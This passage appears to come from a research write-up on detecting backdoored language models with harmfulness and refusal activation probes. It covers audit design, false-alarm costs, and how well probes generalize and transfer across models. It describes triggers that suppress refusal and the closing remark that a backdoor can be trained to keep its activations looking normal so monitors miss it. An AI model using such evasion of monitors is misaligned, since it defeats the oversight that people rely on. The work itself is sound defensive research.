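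The third and fourth inputs resemble the persona and code jailbreaks in *HARC*. The semantic rewriting jailbreaks raise the refusal score, so any rule that requires a low refusal score would miss them. No one has reported a trigger that raises the refusal score, but one could exist.

The combined rule also needs a layer where the two directions differ, unlike layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. To choose layers for its training method, *HARC* uses the score

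$$(1 - |c_{\text{prompt}}|)\,(1 - |c_{\text{answer}}|)\,|c_{\text{harm}}|\,|c_{\text{ref}}|$$

The first two cosines compare harmfulness with refusal, once on the prompt and once on the response. The other two compare the prompt-side and response-side versions of the same concept. A rule that uses only the prompt needs only a large first factor and good accuracy from each probe at that layer.

An alarm from the combined rule means that the model seems about to comply with a harmful request. A trigger is one possible cause, but a jailbreak or a softly worded request can produce the same scores in a model without a backdoor.

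### Audits and live traffic

In an audit with known harmful requests, the harmfulness probe only repeats a label the tester already has. The tester can also see from the outputs whether the model complied, so the refusal probe is useful only if it provides something that reading the outputs doesn't.

The main advantage of a graded score is its sensitivity. If a context raises compliance from 2% to 10%, the tester would need answers to about 150 requests, each with and without the context, before the difference reached three standard errors. A graded score can reveal a shift with far fewer requests, because the tester compares each request's score with and without the context. If rises and drops were equally likely, the refusal score would drop on all ten of ten requests about once in 1,000 tests. The tester still has to compare the drop with those caused by decoy phrases.

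This sensitivity is most useful for weak backdoors and for triggers with near misses. If the trigger is a topic, a related topic might lower the score without changing the answer, and the tester could then try closer variants. An arbitrary phrase may have no near misses that lower the score, which would be consistent with the failure of Hughes and colleagues' refusal-guided search.

A sensible audit would therefore score many contexts and generate answers mainly where the refusal score drops most. Scoring ten requests in each of 10,000 contexts takes 100,000 passes through the model, and the tester might then generate answers for the 100 most suspicious contexts. The tester should also generate answers for a random sample of the others, because a high refusal score followed by compliance would show that the probe has missed something.

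A live monitor has no labels, so it needs the harmfulness reading. Adding the low-refusal condition removes fewer false alarms than one might expect. For harmless requests,

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{both}} = P(\text{harmfulness high}) \times P(\text{refusal low} \mid \text{harmfulness high})$$

If the harmfulness probe flags 1% of harmless requests and 95% of those have a low refusal score, the combined rule still flags 0.95% of harmless requests. Requiring a low refusal score mainly removes alarms on harmful requests that the model refuses. Those alarms are correct detections of harm but need no response.

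### Examples that separate harm from refusal

The usual training set of harmful and harmless requests mixes the two signals. Suppose that harmfulness adds a vector $u$ to the activation and a disposition to refuse adds a vector $v$. If the model refuses a share $p_1$ of the harmful examples and a share $p_0$ of the harmless ones, the difference of means before normalization is

$$r = u + (p_1 - p_0)\,v$$

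A well-aligned model might refuse 98% of the harmful examples and none of the harmless ones, which gives a harmfulness direction of $u + 0.98v$, where $u$ represents harmfulness and $v$ represents refusal. If the model refuses the same share of harmful and harmless examples, $v$ cancels and the direction represents harmfulness alone. The training set therefore needs harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. For the refusal direction, harmful requests should make up the same share of the refused and the answered examples.

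Harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses are hard to collect because a good model rarely makes either mistake. An auditor can calculate the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests, once for refused requests and once for accepted ones, then average the two differences. This cancels the refusal component even if the groups have different sizes, but a mean over five accepted harmful requests will be noisy. The auditor should keep some examples from both groups for testing and report accuracy on each group separately, as Zhao and colleagues do for Latent Guard.

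A refusal probe needs labels based on whether the model refuses. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trains a "refusal-compliance" probe on XSTest, a collection of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them. But those labels mark which prompts a model should refuse. They would be the same for a model that answered every prompt, so this is effectively a second harmfulness probe.

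The same four groups can show what a response-side probe detects. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tests a classifier that reads answer positions in diffusion language models, which generate many tokens in parallel instead of strictly from left to right. The median score was 0.998 for harmful requests that the model answered and 0.008 for harmless requests that it refused. A classifier that detected only refusal would have shown the opposite pattern. But a tenth of the refused harmless requests scored above 0.917, so refusal seems to affect some scores. Refused harmful requests also scored high, which causes the false alarm in the first row of the example.

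### Probes that learn the wording

Even when its training set is balanced, a probe can learn to recognize wording instead of harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token in the final layer of seven chat models. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on held-out prompts from the training collections but fell sharply on new collections. In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions was tested on two new collections and flagged only 0.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 5.4% of the harmless requests in Dolly, so at that threshold it did worse than guessing.

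To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts but kept the sentence structure, for example turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes trained on AdvBench and the harmless Alpaca instructions flagged 74% to 79% of these harmless versions of AdvBench. When the rewrite also changed the phrasing, the probes flagged 0.2% to 17%. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes on the original data, usually above 95%.

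When the researchers asked three of the models directly, they classified at least 96.5% of prompts correctly on each of four collections, so the results don't show that the models lack a harmfulness signal. The training data probably explains part of the failure. A probe trained to separate forbidden questions from ordinary instructions can succeed by telling questions from instructions, but that doesn't help it detect the harmful prompts in AdvBench, which are instructions. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions on AdvBench and Alpaca, which both consist of instructions, and these directions ranked two new harmful collections above Alpaca with average AUROCs of 0.961 and 0.962.

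Maruyama and Pace tested whether a high AUROC requires the model to have learned anything. They fitted harmfulness directions at 39 training checkpoints of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, using seven categories of harmful prompts and a set of Alpaca prompts. AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher near random initialization, before the model had learned anything about harm. Different words produce different activations even in an untrained network, and a few words are enough to separate the harmful prompts from the Alpaca prompts. When the researchers had a language model rewrite the test prompts with new vocabulary, AUROC at the early checkpoints fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8. By the end of training, it was high on the rewritten prompts too, so the finished model seems to represent something beyond vocabulary. LessWrong automatically rejected this exploratory post under the forum's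 rule against AI-written text, but the main finding agrees with that of Wang and colleagues.

As a second control, Maruyama and Pace shuffled the training labels 20 times and fitted a new direction each time. The average AUROC was 0.51, as expected, but individual runs late in training could score much higher or lower by chance. An auditor who tries only one shuffle could easily draw the wrong conclusion about a probe.

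A probe that recognizes words could still flag a harmful request after a trigger suppresses refusal, because the words are still there. However, a text filter could do the same without access to activations, and an alarm from either would not show whether the model represents the request as harmful. Every probe should therefore be compared with a text-only classifier trained on the same examples.

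*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compares probes with text-only classifiers on four base models. The training set is XSTest, which pairs safe questions with unsafe counterparts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with a question about killing a person. On kinds of prompt they hadn't seen, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. The lead was smaller on OR-Bench, another collection of prompts, where the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text-only classifier scored 0.640.

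Testing on entire collections that the probe has never seen also exposes shortcuts. In Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), 11 of the 17 evaluation collections are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier can label their examples correctly just by recognizing the collection. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports that AUROC in Fomin's study was 8 to 16 points lower when the test collection was absent from training.

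David and Fomin recovered some of this loss with little extra computation. They append an instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign, read the probe at the end of the instruction, and discard the instruction before the model answers. This raised average AUROC on unseen collections by 3.8 points in Llama, 3.2 in Gemma and 0.6 in Qwen. An instruction to sort the input into meaningless classes A and B helped about as much, so most of the benefit comes from asking for a classification, although naming the real classes helped at a strict false positive rate. The study includes no backdoored models. Because the probe is now read after any trigger in the prompt, a trigger could interfere with the reading.

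### Covering different kinds of harm

Because harmfulness directions vary across risk categories, a probe fitted on a few kinds of harm may miss others. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds, such as employment scams, data theft and racial hatred. If $s_k(x)$ is the output of probe $k$, the combined score is

$$s(x) = \max_k s_k(x)$$

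In Llama-3.1-8B, mean accuracy fell from 0.90 on test data like the training data to 0.65 on new collections, so adding categories isn't enough to ensure generalization. The 0.90 is also less certain than the number of categories suggests, because each probe had only ten harmful and ten harmless prompts, and a tenth of the data served as the test set.

The highest-scoring words show the same weakness. For employment scams, "website" and "culprit" ranked near the top, but so did "stopped" and "say". The place name "Halifax" was among the top words for both weapons and data theft. With so few prompts, a probe can easily learn accidental features of its examples.

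Taking the maximum also multiplies opportunities for false alarms. If 55 probes made independent errors and each flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the combination would flag

$$1 - 0.99^{55} \approx 42\%$$

To bring the total false alarm rate down to 1%, each probe could flag only about 0.018% of harmless prompts. The actual increase from combining probes should be smaller because they overlap heavily. Shah and colleagues found that, in every layer but one, a single direction accounts for at least 95% of the probes' combined squared length. This could be a general harm direction, but all the probes use Alpaca prompts as their harmless examples, so it might partly represent how Alpaca prompts differ from the other prompts.

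Maruyama and Pace found more variety across harm categories. Their directions for violence, drugs and weapons, financial crime and nonviolent crime were close together, but the direction for privacy violations stayed clearly apart, and the categories never merged into one direction during training. An auditor can start with one direction fitted on a balanced mixture and check its accuracy on each category. It makes sense to add a separate probe for a category that the general one misses, and to choose the thresholds so that all the probes together stay within the false alarm limit.

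### What a 1% false positive rate costs

Comparing detectors by AUROC can greatly understate how much they differ in practice. Llorente-Saguer's optimized directions average an AUROC of 0.982 across 12 small models and catch 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. The ordinary difference of means has almost the same AUROC, 0.975, but catches only 70.6% at that rate. ShieldGemma, a separate guard model with 9 billion parameters, has an AUROC of 0.939 and catches 30.4%.

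Suppose that 50 of 100,000 prompts carry a trigger that makes the model comply with a harmful request, and that the rest are harmless. If the triggered prompts score like ordinary harmful ones, the optimized direction produces

$$0.797 \times 50 \approx 40 \text{ detections} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.01 \times 99{,}950 \approx 1{,}000 \text{ false alarms}$$

About one alarm in 26 is real. The last row of the table shows the estimated effect of a stricter threshold, assuming that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

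| Detector | False positive rate | Caught, of 50 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized direction | 1% | 40 | 1,000 | 3.8% |
| Difference of means | 1% | 35 | 1,000 | 3.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 1% | 15 | 1,000 | 1.5% |
| Optimized direction | 0.1% | 26 | 100 | 21% |

These figures hold only if the trigger leaves the harmfulness score intact. If the trigger also suppresses the model's recognition of harm, or if it redirects harmless requests, the triggered prompts may score like harmless ones. A prompt-side probe would then flag 1% of them, or an expected 0.5 of 50.

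Real traffic also contains harmful requests that the model refuses. If 500 of the 100,000 prompts were of this kind, the harmfulness alarm would raise about 400 more flags. Also requiring a low refusal reading could remove nearly all of these 400, but it would leave most of the 1,000 false alarms on harmless requests.

Llorente-Saguer raised the average TPR across the four chat models to 90.8% by reading the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, compared with 81.3% for max-pooling the bare prompt. The last token is the obvious choice on clean test data, but the separation there also shrinks the most when a model stops refusing. An auditor looking for refusal-suppressing triggers may have to accept a lower TPR on ordinary prompts to get a reading that is more likely to work when refusal is suppressed.

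The false positive rate depends on who uses the model. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful. If 2% of the 100,000 prompts sounded harmful but were benign, they would cause 580 to 840 false alarms. A service for nurses or security researchers would have many more false alarms.

Thresholds don't carry over between collections either. Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, and it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The operator should set the threshold using harmless prompts that resemble the expected traffic. If a threshold flags 10 of 1,000 such prompts, its actual false positive rate could be from about 0.4% to 1.6%. If it flags 100 of 10,000, the range narrows to roughly 0.8% to 1.2%.

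Checking the flagged prompts a second time can help more than improving the probe. Suppose a slower classifier checks each flagged exchange, catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. The 1,040 alarms would shrink to about 46, of which 36 would be real. This estimate is optimistic because harmless prompts that sound harmful are likely to set off both detectors.

Triggered prompts also share the trigger, which false alarms usually don't contain. If 40 of the 1,040 flagged prompts contain "Quartz ledger:" and almost no other traffic does, a simple comparison of phrase counts will find the trigger. This wouldn't help with a trigger such as the current year, which would appear in every prompt.

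### Fitting a new probe or borrowing one

The auditor can fit the probe on the suspect model or reuse one already fitted on a trusted related model, such as the suspect model's base model. A reused probe needs no new labeled activations, and the attacker had no chance to influence its direction.

In Llorente-Saguer's tests, directions from base models mostly worked on the instruction-tuned versions. For three of the four families, the TPR at 1% FPR was at most 7.3 percentage points lower with the base model's direction than with the tuned model's own. For Gemma-3, it was 0.175 with the base model's direction and 0.751 with the tuned model's own. In the example with 50 triggered prompts, the base model's direction would detect about 9 instead of 38.

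Tsatsos found good transfer in larger models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning had rotated the harm direction by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027. If rotation by an angle $\theta$ were the only source of loss, and each class formed a round cloud of equal size, a borrowed probe would keep a share

$$\frac{d'_{\text{borrowed}}}{d'_{\text{own}}} = \cos\theta$$

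of the separation that the model's own probe achieves. For the largest rotations, this predicts 82% to 86%. The measured shares were 88% to 98%, possibly because some of the rotation was in directions that hardly affect the scores. Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, so a rotation of this size is no sign of tampering.

The thresholds are again a problem despite the good AUROCs. On the models that Tsatsos tested after distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs), the borrowed probes flagged 38% to 68% of the benign prompts that sound harmful, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models.

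Duan reports much worse transfer. The study froze probes from two chat models, applied them to altered versions of those models, and counted a loss of at least 0.05 in AUROC as a big drop. The harmfulness probes had a big drop in 35.9% of all tests. A third of the tests involved quantization, which stores the weights with less precision and rarely caused a big drop, so the rate after fine-tuning must have been at least half. Over all the tests, median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

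The choice of token and layer may explain much of the difference between these results. Tsatsos averages the last eight tokens of the bare prompt and selects a layer that works well, while Duan reads the last token of the chat-formatted prompt at six fixed layers. In a smaller set of tests, the harmfulness probes degraded mainly after training on refusal and safety, and barely changed after training on privacy. A change in refusal would likely disturb a harmfulness probe that reads the last token of the chat-formatted prompt.

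When a probe trained on the original model fails on an altered version, the altered model's activations usually still contain the signal. In 42 of Duan's tests, retraining the probe on the altered model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. In another set of tests, a map from the altered model's activations to the original's, fitted on unlabeled prompts, repaired all 111 failing cases. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) also fits maps on unlabeled text, in this case for transfer between model families, and finds that simple mean-difference probes transfer best.

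Training against a probe may not erase the signal either. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tunes models against harmfulness detectors and then fits a new probe. The new probe separates harmful from benign examples almost as well as one fitted on the base model.

Fitting the probe on the suspect model is therefore the better default, provided the auditor has the model's weights and checks the examples for signs of the backdoor, such as stock refusals. The auditor can still run a borrowed probe for comparison. If the two probes disagree strongly on ordinary harmful requests, normal fine-tuning is a likely explanation. If they agree on those requests and disagree only in one context, that context is worth examining. Response-side probes also need to be fitted on the suspect model, perhaps more urgently than prompt-side ones. In 12 of Duan's tests,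 AUROC fell by 0.082 for frozen response-side probes and by 0.030 for frozen prompt-side probes.

An attacker can also train a backdoor to keep the activations looking normal, as Hughes and colleagues did in some of their models. Both the new probe and the borrowed one might then miss it.
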